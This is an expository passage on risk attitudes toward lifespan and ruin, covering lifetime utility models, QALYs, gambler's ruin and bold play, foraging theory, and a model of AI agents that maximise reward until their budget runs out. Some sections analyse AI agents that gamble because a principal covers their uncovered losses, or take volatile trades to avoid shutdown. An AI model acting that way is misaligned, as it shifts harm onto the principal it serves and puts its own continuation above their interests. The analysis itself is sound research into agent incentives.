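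Making u more concave does not change this. A person with a more concave u dislikes uneven consumption more, but a life twice as long at the same level of consumption is still worth twice as much. Bommier observes that earlier papers on risk aversion and mortality varied only the curvature of u. Similarly, a software agent whose reward in each period is a concave function of the resources it uses can still be risk-neutral in the number of periods.

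Bommier's alternative drops impatience and applies a further function φ to the lifetime total:

U = φ(∫ u(c(t)) dt), with the integral running from birth to death.

If φ is concave, the person is risk-averse in years, which can be mistaken for impatience. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a year and has a 50% chance of failing after the first year. It can have one extra unit in the first year or two extra units in the second. The early bonus gives a lifetime total of 2 if the agent fails and 3 if it doesn't. The late bonus gives 1 or 4. Both average 2.5, so an agent that is risk-neutral about its lifetime total is indifferent. A risk-averse agent takes the early bonus to avoid a life that is both short and poor. An observer who knew the odds of failure but assumed the agent was risk-neutral would conclude that it discounts the future.

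In the additive model, a person discounts future consumption at the hazard rate of death plus a rate of pure impatience. Bommier's model replaces pure impatience with a term that grows with the concavity of φ. Bommier's *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (2006) showed that with realistic mortality rates and an exponential φ (the CARA case), discounting is approximately exponential.

Observed choices may not show which model is right. Bommier proves that, for a given pattern of mortality, his model can match as closely as one likes the choices of any additive model with positive discount rates. The models' predictions differ when mortality changes. If the danger of death disappears, the person in Bommier's model stops discounting, while an impatient person still discounts at their rate of time preference. Similarly, two AI agents might behave identically in a test environment with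 one hazard rate and differently after their operators move them to a safer one.

The literature uses "risk-neutral" in two ways when discussing length of life. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, define an index of risk aversion over length of life that equals zero in the additive model even when the person discounts. The index is based on the difference between how people discount years of life and consumption, so ordinary impatience cancels out. Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, point out that someone who is risk-neutral over discounted years is risk-averse over undiscounted years. The two statements are compatible because they concern different quantities.

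### Are people neutral about years of life?

Health economists compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, a year in poorer health usually counts as less, and death counts as zero. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, list risk neutrality among the assumptions behind the conventional measure. Under this assumption, a person is indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none.

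Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the QALY formula requires little else besides risk neutrality. They consider a person who obeys the expected-utility axioms and spends the rest of their life in one state of health. Risk neutrality makes utility a straight line in years for each state. If the person also regards all states of health as equivalent when they last zero years, the lines start from the same point, which the analyst can set at zero. The value of a life is then its length in years multiplied by the slope of the line for its state of health, which is the QALY formula. Someone who accepts risk neutrality in every state of health can therefore reject the formula only by rejecting expected utility or the condition about zero years. Conversely, under expected utility, the formula implies both risk neutrality and the condition about zero years.

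The main reason to assume risk neutrality is convenience. If every year counts equally, analysts can add up years across changing states of health and across many people. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that tests generally find violations of this assumption, and they conclude that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are at best an approximation. Turner and colleagues describe a newer framework, Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness, that allows for risk aversion and treats the conventional QALY as a special case.

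Delprat, Leroux and Michaud (2013), in *Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk*, asked 1,425 Americans aged 40 to 60 to choose between living to 80 for certain and an even chance of living to 70 or 90, assuming that their health and standard of living stayed the same. About 38% preferred the certain option, 35% preferred the gamble and only 26% were indifferent. When the gamble was between 65 and 95, the share preferring certainty rose to 59% and the share preferring the gamble fell to 19%. People with higher incomes were more often risk-averse about lifespan, the opposite of the pattern the paper cites for money.

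The average coefficient of risk aversion, excluding people who never switched their answer as the terms changed, was about 0.009 per year. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 has a similar coefficient. Someone with the average coefficient would give up about five months to avoid the gamble between 70 and 90. However, many respondents had coefficients well above or below zero.

Hammitt and Tuncel (2015) found a similar split in France. They asked more than 1,000 people to compare three ways of reducing their risk of death, each of which added about a month to life expectancy. One reduced the risk only for the next ten years, another subtracted the same amount from every future year's risk, and the third cut every future year's risk by the same fraction. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between them. The three most common rankings were indifference, the order a risk-seeking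 person would choose, and the reverse of that order. Together, these covered more than half of the respondents.

These surveys used hypothetical choices, but evidence from wages also counts against neutrality. Bommier and Villeneuve used estimates of how much extra pay workers of different ages require for dangerous jobs. With average discount rates of 3% to 7%, the additive model explained at most 58% of the variation with age. A model that replaced impatience with risk aversion over length of life explained 89% to 96%.

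People also tend to be cautious when choosing how long others will live. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) asked participants with no stake in the outcome to choose lifespans for two anonymous groups. In one question, the first group could either live for 30 years for certain or have an even chance of living for 20 or 40, while the second group would live for 40 years either way. Overall, participants showed substantial risk aversion. An agent that manages risks to human life by maximising expected years would therefore often choose differently from the people it serves.

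### When several options have infinite expected lifespan

A constant 1% yearly risk of failure gives an expected lifespan of 100 years, while a 50% risk gives two years. Expected lifespan therefore distinguishes the two risks, whereas the chance of surviving for ever is zero under both. But very different options can still have infinite expected lifespans, and this measure then ranks them equally.

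| Option | Expected lifespan | Expected periods among the first 100 | Expected periods among the first 1,000 | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of running for ever, otherwise immediate shutdown | infinite | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| 1% chance of running for ever, otherwise immediate shutdown | infinite | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of reaching the nth period is 1/n | infinite | 5.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

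An agent with the third option is certain to fail eventually, but its expected lifespan, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. Its hazard rate keeps falling with age, as might happen to a machine whose weak parts fail early. Economic models of human life usually exclude this case. For example, Bommier and Villeneuve assume that the hazard rate of death tends to infinity with age, and call the assumption purely technical.

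An agent that compares only expected lifespans violates independence. It prefers running for ever to immediate shutdown, but mixing each of these half and half with running for ever makes both expected lifespans infinite, so the agent becomes indifferent. It would also give up a guaranteed billion years for a one-in-a-billion chance of running for ever. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this feature infinity-obsessed and argue that reckless theories in general share it.

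The rule of preferring whichever option does better at all sufficiently distant dates also breaks these ties if it compares expected periods completed instead of survival chances. It ranks the 90% chance first, the 1% chance second and the third option last, but it again violates continuity, since any chance of running for ever beats any finite life. Fixing a single date or discounting satisfies all four axioms, but the ranking then depends on which date or discount factor the designer chooses. Counting only the first 100 periods puts the third option ahead of the 1% chance, and counting the first 1,000 reverses the order. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 also reverses it.

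## When does minimising the chance of ruin call for caution, and when for gambling?

An agent that cares only about avoiding ruin, or about reaching a safe level of wealth, has no fixed attitude to financial risk. It should stake as little as possible when each bet favours it and it has plenty of time, but it may do best to stake everything when the odds are against it or time is short.

If the agent can survive by doing nothing, it should refuse every bet, however good, because no gain can improve a survival chance of 100%. It has a reason to bet only if doing nothing could ruin it, for example because it has running costs or a debt to repay.

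### From 50 units to 100

Suppose an agent has 50 units of money. It is safe for good once it has 100 and ruined if it reaches zero. Each bet wins or loses the amount staked, with a probability p of winning and q = 1 − p of losing. Let h(i) be the agent's chance of reaching a target N before zero if it has i units and stakes one unit at a time. After one bet it has either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

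h(i) = p·h(i + 1) + q·h(i − 1), or equivalently h(i + 1) − h(i) = (q/p)·(h(i) − h(i − 1)).

Each further unit therefore adds q/p times as much to the chance of success as the unit before. Adding up these steps, with h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1, gives the gambler's-ruin formula:

h(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N) for p ≠ 1/2, and h(i) = i/N for p = 1/2.

If the fixed stake is larger than one unit, i and N are measured in stakes rather than units. For an agent that bets 10 units at a time and needs to get from 50 units to 100, i is 5 and N is 10.

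| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching 100 if each bet wins 55% of the time | If each bet wins 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| 25 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 55% | 45% |

An agent that minimises its chance of ruin will almost surely succeed by betting one unit at a time if the odds are favourable. When the odds are unfavourable, this strategy succeeds only about 4 times in 100,000, and an agent with the same objective does far better to bet everything at once.

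Bet size matters because it changes how much money the agent stakes in total. The agent ends with either 100 units or nothing, so its average final wealth is 100 times its chance of success. That average also equals the initial 50 units plus the average gain or loss on all its bets. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, the agent gains an average of a tenth of a unit per unit staked, and with a 45% chance it loses a tenth. A single bet of 50 therefore shifts the average final wealth by 5 units, while betting one unit at a time takes about 500 bets on average and shifts it by almost 50. To maximise its chance of success, the agent should stake as much as possible in total when the odds are favourable and as little as possible when they are unfavourable.

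Suppose someone offers each agent a fair coin flip, double or nothing, on its 50 units. The agent whose other bets win 55% of the time refuses, because accepting would cut its chance of success from nearly 100% to 50%. The agent whose other bets win only 45% of the time accepts, because doing so raises its chance from 45% to 50%. The first agent is therefore risk-averse about money, and the second is risk-seeking.

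An agent that maximises expected wealth does the reverse. It bets everything in a favourable game, as Thorp (2006) points out, and nothing in an unfavourable one.

Caution also takes time. If the agent had to reach 100 units within 40 bets, staking one unit at a time would leave it short even if it won every bet. If it had 50 units and only one bet left, it would have to stake them all, whatever the odds.

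### Bold play

The all-in bet is an instance of a general result by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. As *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* describes it, a gambler has a fortune f, measured as a fraction of the target, and wins each even-money bet with a fixed probability below 1/2. The gambler may stake any amount up to f. The strategy most likely to reach the target is to stake

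min{f, 1 − f}

every time. Dubins and Savage called this bold play. A bold gambler stakes everything when at or below half the target and otherwise stakes just enough to reach it. With 80 units and a target of 100, for example, the gambler stakes 20 and still has 60 after a loss. Starting from 20 units with a 45% chance of winning each bet, bold play reaches 100 about 15% of the time. Unit stakes succeed about once in ten million attempts.

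Whether bold play is best depends on the rules of the game. Dubins showed that it need not be if the chance of winning varies with the gambler's fortune, even if that chance is always below 1/2. Limits on stakes can matter too. For example, if a casino caps each stake at a fraction of the target strictly between 1/4 and 1/3, bold play is not optimal when the chance of winning is small enough, but it remains optimal if the cap is 1/3, 1/4 or any other fraction of the form 1/n. In the basic even-money game, bold play is still best if the gambler discounts later success, but discounting can change the best strategy in some games with other payoffs.

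Another condition applies when an opponent also chooses stakes. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) describes a contest in which two players compete for a fixed total and a larger stake improves a player's chance of winning the turn. If the game is unfavourable and the odds satisfy a convexity condition, the best reply to an opponent who bets one unit at a time is to bet everything.

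An agent may not know whether the odds favour it. Suppose its bets are equally likely to win 55% or 45% of the time. Every fixed stake in the table then gives the same 50% chance of success, because its success rates under the two odds add up to 100%. The agent can do better by learning from its early results. It could stake single units until it has either 60 or 40, and switch to bold play only if it reaches 40. This plan succeeds about 94% of the time if the odds are good and 29% if they are bad, for an average of about 62%. But it does worse than unit stakes when the odds are good, and worse than an immediate all-in bet when they are bad.

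*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies an agent with a limited budget that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It proves that no policy has the lowest chance of ruin under every possible set of odds. The paper therefore looks for policies that no other policy can improve on under some odds without doing worse under others.

### Why the safest stake may not grow with wealth

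An agent that must keep betting for ever has no target at which it can stop. Its chance of never going broke is the limit of the gambler's-ruin formula as N grows. This is zero if p is 1/2 or less. If p is greater and the agent stakes one unit at a time from wealth w, the chance is

1 − (q/p)^w = 1 − exp(−αw), with α = ln(p/q).

This is the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility function. At 55%, α is about 0.2, and an agent with 10 units has an 87% chance of surviving forever.

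In 1965 the statistician Thomas Ferguson conjectured that maximising exponential utility of final wealth and minimising the chance of ruin are intrinsically related. Browne (1995), in *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm with a Random Risk Process*, confirmed this for a firm when cash earns no interest. The firm has a random cash flow that it cannot control. It can invest in one risky stock but cannot eliminate the danger of bankruptcy.

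A simple version of the model shows where the result comes from. The firm's income averages c a year with standard deviation b. Each unit invested in the stock gains m a year on average, with standard deviation σ, independently of income. If the firm keeps an amount f in the stock, its wealth grows by c + mf a year on average with variance b² + σ²f². When both fluctuate continuously as Brownian motions, the limit of many small independent steps, and average growth is positive, the chance of eventual ruin from wealth w is

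exp(−2w(c + mf) / (b² + σ²f²)).

The firm minimises this by making the ratio of average growth to variance as large as possible, which gives

f* = √((c/m)² + (b/σ)²) − c/m.

Wealth does not appear in this formula. Suppose income averages 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and the stock returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. The safest stake is about 34. If the firm has 100 units and invests nothing, its chance of eventual ruin is 13.5%. A constant stake of 34 lowers it to 2.5%, while a constant stake of 100 gives 9%. Some investment makes the firm safer because the returns build a reserve against bad years, but above the safest stake the added volatility outweighs the extra growth.

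An agent with CARA utility would also choose f* if its coefficient of risk aversion were m/(σ²f*), or about 0.037 here. This is because the firm's best stake, like a CARA agent's, is the same at every level of wealth. A firm with 200 units can go bankrupt only by first losing 100 and then another 100. Income and investment opportunities don't depend on wealth, so the second fall is as likely as the first, and the chance of both is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 0.06%. The firm therefore faces the same problem of preventing the next fall however much wealth it has. If cash earned interest, a rich firm would have a higher income than a poor one and this argument would fail.

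The firm therefore keeps 34 units in the stock whether it has 100 or 10,000. With 10,000, it leaves more than 99% of its wealth idle. If it has only 10, it has to borrow the other 24. Unlike the bold gambler, it doesn't raise its stake as ruin approaches, because its investment is favourable and it has no deadline.

### The energy-budget rule

A small bird in winter has a deadline, because it cannot feed at night and must store enough energy by dusk to last until morning. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens used this problem to work out when an animal should prefer a variable source of food to a steady one.

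Suppose the bird must gain R units of food by nightfall and uses the same source all day. Its total intake is the sum of many small rewards, so it approximately follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of surviving the night is

P(intake ≥ R) = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Because Φ increases with z, the bird should minimise (R − μ)/σ. If the mean exceeds the requirement, this fraction is negative, and a smaller standard deviation makes it more negative. If the mean falls short, the fraction is positive, and a larger standard deviation brings it closer to zero. With equal means, the bird should therefore avoid variance when it expects to meet its requirement and seek variance when it does not. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. For a requirement of 100 units, the chances of survival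 are:

| Average intake | Steady source (standard deviation 5) | Variable source (standard deviation 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 40 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

A bird that expects to fall short of its requirement would even accept less food on average in exchange for more variability. A variable source averaging only 84 units would give it a 21% chance of survival, against 2.3% from a steady source averaging 90. The last row shows that the choice hardly matters when the bird is far from its requirement. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* similarly describes a reformulation of the rule in which the best policy is again indifference to risk at very low and very high energy budgets.

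The same calculation applies to an AI agent whose operator will shut it down unless its account reaches a set balance by Friday. If its ordinary trades are unlikely to reach that balance, it has a reason to prefer more volatile ones, even if their average returns are worse.

Stephens's model assumes that the animal cannot switch food sources during the day. Houston and Rosenström (2023) explain in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that the rule still holds if the animal can switch, provided it compares the threshold with the reserves it currently expects to have at dusk. A bird that gambles successfully in the morning should therefore become cautious in the afternoon.

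Changing the other assumptions can weaken or strengthen the case for gambling. If the bird has to survive many nights, reserves above tonight's minimum make tomorrow safer, but each extra unit helps less than the last, which favours caution. If the bird can also reproduce once its reserves pass a higher threshold, constant danger from predators can favour gambling even when its average intake is sufficient, because it may not live to try again.

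A second threshold can also make a moderate gamble the best choice. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, survival alone is worth 5 and survival with reproduction is worth 7. A steady source guarantees survival without reproduction, for a value of 5. A moderately variable source guarantees survival and allows reproduction half the time, for an average of 6. A highly variable source allows reproduction half the time but otherwise leaves the animal to starve, for an average of only 3.5. Researchers have found that rufous hummingbirds prefer intermediate variability, which would fit such a model.

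### Do animals follow the rule?

The first direct test, by Thomas Caraco and colleagues in 1980, used yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds. The same birds preferred constant rewards when they could expect enough food for the day and variable rewards when they could not. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reported a larger set of experiments on four birds of a related species.

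Caraco found that a junco in an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light ate about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate about 163 in the first 90 minutes, so it needed 602 more. Caraco then removed the food for one, two or four hours before supplying seeds at a controlled rate, so that the birds could expect to get more than they needed, roughly enough or far too little.

In each experiment, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, such as four. The other had the same average but gave either a smaller or a larger number with equal probability, such as one or seven. The bird first made 24 forced visits, 12 to each station, to learn what they offered. It then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

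| Expected seeds, with 602 needed | Experiments | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 585 | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 270 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

These results match the rule closely, but the design had a flaw. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories* that the experimenters made each bird wait longer after a large reward than after a small one, to keep its overall intake on schedule. The variable station therefore varied the delay as well as the amount of food, and animals almost always prefer variable delays. The fixed schedule also prevented a hungry bird from increasing its hourly intake by gambling. Caraco and colleagues (1990) avoided the problem by changing the temperature instead. They gave yellow-eyed juncos a choice between four seeds and an even chance of one or seven. The birds preferred the variable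 option at 1°C and the constant one at 19°C, though Kacelnik and Bateson's table records some indifference in the cold.

Other species have followed the rule much less reliably. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 papers covering 28 species. Of the 19 studies that changed animals' energy budgets and varied the amount of food, 14 found at least some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding variance to seeking it. Studies that varied the delay before food found no convincing switch. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true number of failures was higher, because null results are harder to publish. According to Houston and Rosenström, a later review by Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies.

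Mice did the opposite in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*: well-fed mice were indifferent between safe and risky sources of sucrose, while mice deprived of food or water were strongly risk-averse. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when travel between patches was short and became indifferent when it was long. This shift was in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer the variable patches.

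The order of an animal's choices provides a more detailed test of the rule. Houston and Rosenström note that rats, monkeys and people often repeat a risky choice after a win and switch away from it after a loss. The rule never predicts switching away after a loss, because a loss puts the animal further below its requirement and gives it more reason to gamble.

The calculation shows what maximises survival under stated conditions, so these failures do not refute it. They suggest that the conditions often do not hold or that animals do not calculate this way. A mouse that has missed a meal may not be in danger of dying that night, and a bird must learn the odds, which it already knows in the model. Animals also have alternatives that the experiments remove. One of Caraco's reviewers suggested that an animal in a chronically poor environment might survive better by reducing its energy needs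 and continuing to avoid risk.

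## What happens when an agent earns reward only until its budget runs out?

An agent that maximises total reward until ruin values survival only because a ruined agent earns nothing more. It also disregards any part of a loss that its budget cannot cover. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the first feature can make the agent cautious, while the second can make it gamble. The agent is risk-neutral when its budget is large. When its budget is small, it is cautious if many rounds remain and inclined to gamble if few remain.

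### Clipped rewards

As described earlier, an agent with b units left that meets an outcome worth R earns the clipped reward max(−b, R). Its budget changes by the same amount, and it stops if the budget reaches zero. The agent knows the odds of every outcome and plans for a fixed number of steps. Let v(t, b) be the most it can expect to earn from step t onwards. Then v(t, b) is the highest value, over the available actions, of

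E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b, action) · v(t + 1, b′),

where the sum covers only positive budgets b′. The first term contains the limited liability. It cuts off the worst losses, which favours gambles. The second term is the agent's expected future reward, which it forfeits if it goes broke, so this term favours safety.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant talking to a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person leaves when it runs out. The assistant can reply in three ways.

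| Reply | Outcomes | Average reward | Clipped average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the highest average reward. But with one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, because a loss of 100 would take away only the 10 it has left. It prefers this answer in the last round whenever its budget is below 50.

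The objective can also be written another way. Every run that ends in ruin has the same total clipped reward, −b, where b is the budget at the start. The agent's expected reward is therefore

P(survival) × (average reward in the runs that survive) − b × P(ruin).

This formula doesn't include the size of the loss that causes the ruin. An agent with one unit left loses that unit and any later earnings when it goes broke, and near the end it has little left to earn.

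### A game with two coins

In a second example, the agent starts with a budget of one unit. In each round it flips a silver coin, which always adds 1 to the budget, or a gold coin, which adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. The game stops if the budget reaches zero. Silver has a higher average payoff and no risk, so an agent that had to cover its losses in full would always choose it.

We can find the best plan for an agent with limited liability by working backwards from the last round. Let Vₖ(b) be the highest expected final budget with k rounds left and b units in hand. The final budget includes the starting budget, which is the same for every plan, so it ranks plans in the same order as total reward.

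With one round left, silver gives b + 1. If b is 10 or less, a loss on gold leaves nothing, so gold gives (b + 10)/2 on average. Gold is better below 8 units and silver is better above. So

V₁(b) = b/2 + 5 for b between 0 and 8, and V₁(b) = b + 1 for b above 8.

With two rounds left and 11 units, flipping silver leaves the agent with 12 units, which have a value of V₁(12) = 13. Flipping gold leaves it with either 21 units or 1 unit, for an average value of ½V₁(21) + ½V₁(1) = 11 + 2.75 = 13.75, so the agent flips gold. With 2 units, also with two rounds left, both coins have a value of 6.5.

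With three rounds and one unit left, starting with silver therefore gives 6.5, while starting with gold gives ½ × 13.75 = 6.875, so the agent starts with gold. The same method gives the values for other horizons.

| Rounds left | Silver first | Gold first | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 | gold |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | either |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.875 | gold |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 | either |
| 5 | 7.625 | 7.719 | gold |
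| 6 | 8.063 | 8.063 | either |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | either |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | either |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 | silver |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | silver |

Over k rounds, where k is at least 8, an agent that always flips silver ends with 1 + k units. An agent that starts with gold has a 50% chance of reaching 11 units, after which it can do no better than flip silver, so its expected final total is (10 + k)/2 units. Always flipping silver gives the higher expected total whenever k is more than 8.

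An agent with a larger budget can choose to take more risk than one with a smaller budget. With two rounds left, an agent with 10 units flips the silver coin, but an agent with 11 flips the gold one. If the agent with 11 units loses, it still has one unit to stake in the last round, where it could gain 10 and someone else would cover most of the possible loss. If the agent with 10 units flipped gold and lost, it would have nothing left to stake.

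The function V₁ plays the same role here as the robot's utility for fuel did earlier. It jumps from 0 to just over 5 as soon as the agent has any money, which makes the agent averse to ruin. It then rises by half a unit for each extra unit of budget up to 8 units, and by a full unit after that. This steepening makes the agent risk-seeking. The agent remains risk-neutral in clipped reward, since that is what it maximises, but its attitude to ordinary money depends on its budget and the number of rounds left.

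### When each attitude appears

Four general results describe the three attitudes. Lemma 1 shows that, for any number of remaining steps, there is a budget above which the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward. This threshold falls as the end approaches. If the budget is larger than the greatest possible loss multiplied by the number of steps left, the agent cannot go broke, so it bears every loss in full and has no reason to depart from risk neutrality. In the coin game, 10 units per remaining round is always enough, and a smaller budget is often enough. For example, with two rounds left, silver is strictly better with a budget of 15 units or more.

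Theorem 1 gives a condition for caution. Suppose one action offers the best chance of surviving the next step at every budget, and at low budgets its chance is higher than any other action's by at least β. The agent chooses it at those budgets if

β ≥ (g + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

Here g is the largest amount of clipped reward that the agent gives up in this step by playing safe, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest future rewards it might expect after this step if it is still operating. Over a long horizon, v_max grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the gap between v_max and v_min often does not. When it does not, a slightly better chance of survival is enough to make the agent cautious.

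With nine rounds left in the coin game, β is ½ for budgets up to 10. The largest sacrifice is 3.5, because gold's clipped average at a budget of one unit is 4.5 and silver gives 1. The agent expects to earn 8 more units in the remaining rounds whatever its budget, so the condition is ½ ≥ 3.5/8, which holds. With eight rounds left, the condition fails, and an agent with one unit is indifferent between the coins.

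Theorem 2 is a similar result about surviving to the end of the horizon. The agent takes the action most likely to keep it alive until then if the increase in survival probability, multiplied by the current budget, is at least as large as the probability-weighted reward it gives up in surviving runs. This follows from the formula above, in which a ruined agent loses exactly its current budget.

Theorem 3 covers gambling. Define an action's upside as its average reward when every loss counts as zero. This is 5 for gold and 1 for silver. If the budget is so small that any loss would end the run, the agent chooses the action with the greatest upside, provided that its advantage in upside is at least

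v_max × P(the other action avoids a loss) − v_min × P(the risky action avoids a loss) + b.

In the last round there is no future reward, so the expression reduces to b. Gold's upside is 4 units greater than silver's, so the theorem guarantees that an agent with up to 4 units flips gold. Direct calculation shows that an agent with up to 8 units does too. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as the paper notes.

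According to one summary sentence in the paper, large budgets and long horizons both encourage caution. This is inconsistent with Lemma 1, under which a large enough budget makes the agent risk-neutral. Caution requires both a long horizon and a small budget.

The results also assume that the agent has a single resource, knows all the odds and plans perfectly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues list these as limitations.

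### When the principal pays the rest

If an agent loses more than its budget, the principal it acts for may have to pay the rest. In the three-round coin game, the agent's best plan is to flip gold in the first round and, if it wins, again in the second. In the last round, it flips silver if it has 21 units and gold if it has only one. This plan bankrupts the agent 62.5% of the time, and each bankruptcy leaves the principal 9 units to pay. The agent's expected final balance is 6.875 units, but the principal's expected return after paying those debts is 1.25. Three silver flips would guarantee 4.

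Penalising the bad outcome more heavily does not stop the agent from choosing gold. Suppose the principal raises the loss on gold from 10 to 1,000. In the last round, an agent with one unit can still lose only that unit, so gold is still worth 5.5 to it and silver 2. In the three-round game, the larger penalty removes any reason to flip gold twice, because an agent that won the first flip would run out of budget if it lost the second. But every best plan still includes one gold flip, so the agent has a 50% chance of leaving the principal with a debt of nearly 1,000.

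Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal must instead reward the alternatives. They assume that the principal can attach a reward to each outcome and budget but not directly to an action. They state in Proposition 1 that the principal can make the agent avoid an outcome completely if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that produces it. The principal does this by adding a large enough bonus to the other action's outcomes. For example, the reward for silver would have to rise from 1 to more than 4.5 to attract an agent with one unit of budget in the last round.

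This remedy may not be available, because the assistant's moderate and extremely detailed answers can both satisfy the person, and a bonus for satisfaction would reward both. Asking for more detail is the only reply that shares no outcome with the other two. A large bonus for that reply's outcome would stop the assistant from giving the dangerous answer, but it would also stop the assistant from answering at all, unless the principal paid the bonus only at low budgets.

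The argument against penalties also depends on the clipping. A trading firm training an agent could subtract the full loss from the agent's score, including the part that the agent's account did not cover. The agent would then always flip silver, as a fully liable player would. This works only if the firm knows the size of the uncovered loss. A company whose agent gives medical advice may not be able to estimate the harm that a bad answer causes after the conversation ends.

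A conflict can also arise when, from the principal's point of view, the agent covers all its losses but plans for too few rounds. Longer plans take more computation, so a designer may have the agent plan for only three rounds even though the principal intends to run it for ten. The agent then flips gold first, but the principal would prefer silver, which gives 11 units over ten rounds, compared with 10 for starting with gold.

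Extending the horizon makes the agent more cautious. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's current plan divided by the survival advantage of the safer action, so the horizon may have to be much longer if that action is only slightly safer. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the extremely detailed answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. However, even with a longer fixed horizon, an agent that has a low budget after losses will gamble in the last few rounds, unless its operator keeps extending the horizon.

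### Learning the odds before going broke

The agent in this model knows the odds, but a real one usually has to learn them. Computer scientists study this kind of learning with multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Perotto and colleagues (2019) introduced the survival bandit in *Open Problem*. In this version, rewards can be negative, and the agent's budget rises and falls with them. In older budgeted bandits, each choice uses up part of a fixed budget, whatever reward it brings.

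Negative rewards make experimentation dangerous. A standard bandit algorithm tries each arm several times before it settles on one. An agent with a budget of five units and ten arms, each of which might lose it one unit per try, could run out of budget before it has tried them all. The agent therefore has to balance exploration, earning and safety. Perotto and colleagues asked how to measure performance when these aims conflict, whether existing methods for risk-averse or budgeted bandits would apply, and what strategy would be best.

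*The Survival Bandit Problem* divides the shortfall in reward into two parts. The first is the reward lost by choosing inferior arms, calculated as if the agent could not run out of budget. The second is the reward lost because the budget runs out. Over a long horizon, total reward is roughly the probability of never running out of budget multiplied by the reward of an agent without a budget limit, so a good policy has to both choose good arms and make running out unlikely.

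The paper gives an informal reason to expect most of the danger at the start. A sensible policy that survives the first √T of its T rounds has mostly earned positive rewards and built up a budget of about √T. If rewards are between −1 and 1, for example, it should have a reserve on the order of 100 after 100 of 10,000 rounds. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of ruin and constructs policies that reach it. It then uses these to build a policy for total reward that no other policy can improve on in the sense described earlier.

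### Firms that pay out their earnings

Some agents are certain to be ruined even though they are cautious when close to bankruptcy and would have a positive probability of surviving if they acted differently. Dutta and Radner (1999) reach this conclusion for firms that maximise expected profit in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. Milton Friedman and other economists had argued that competition eliminates firms that do not maximise profit, so economists can assume that the surviving firms maximise it.

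In the model, a firm's capital grows with its random earnings and shrinks when its owner withdraws money. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Profit is the expected total of all withdrawals, discounted at the market rate of interest, so money left in the firm doesn't count as profit until the owner withdraws it.

The best policy is to choose a level of capital b*, withdraw nothing below it and withdraw any excess above it. Each extra unit of capital makes the firm safer and may give it better investments, but it helps less than the last, and beyond b* it is worth more withdrawn than kept. The firm's capital therefore never stays above b*. Each time the firm reaches b*, there is a positive probability that a run of losses will bankrupt it before it returns. If this probability were 1%, the firm would return to b* an average of 99 times before failing. Dutta and Radner prove that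 the expected time to failure is finite however much capital the firm starts with.

An owner can avoid certain failure by withdrawing a constant amount smaller than average earnings. The ruin formula for Browne's firm then applies, with withdrawals subtracted from average growth. If earnings average 5 a year with a standard deviation of 10, and the owner starts with 50 units and withdraws 3 a year, the firm has about an 86% chance of surviving for ever.

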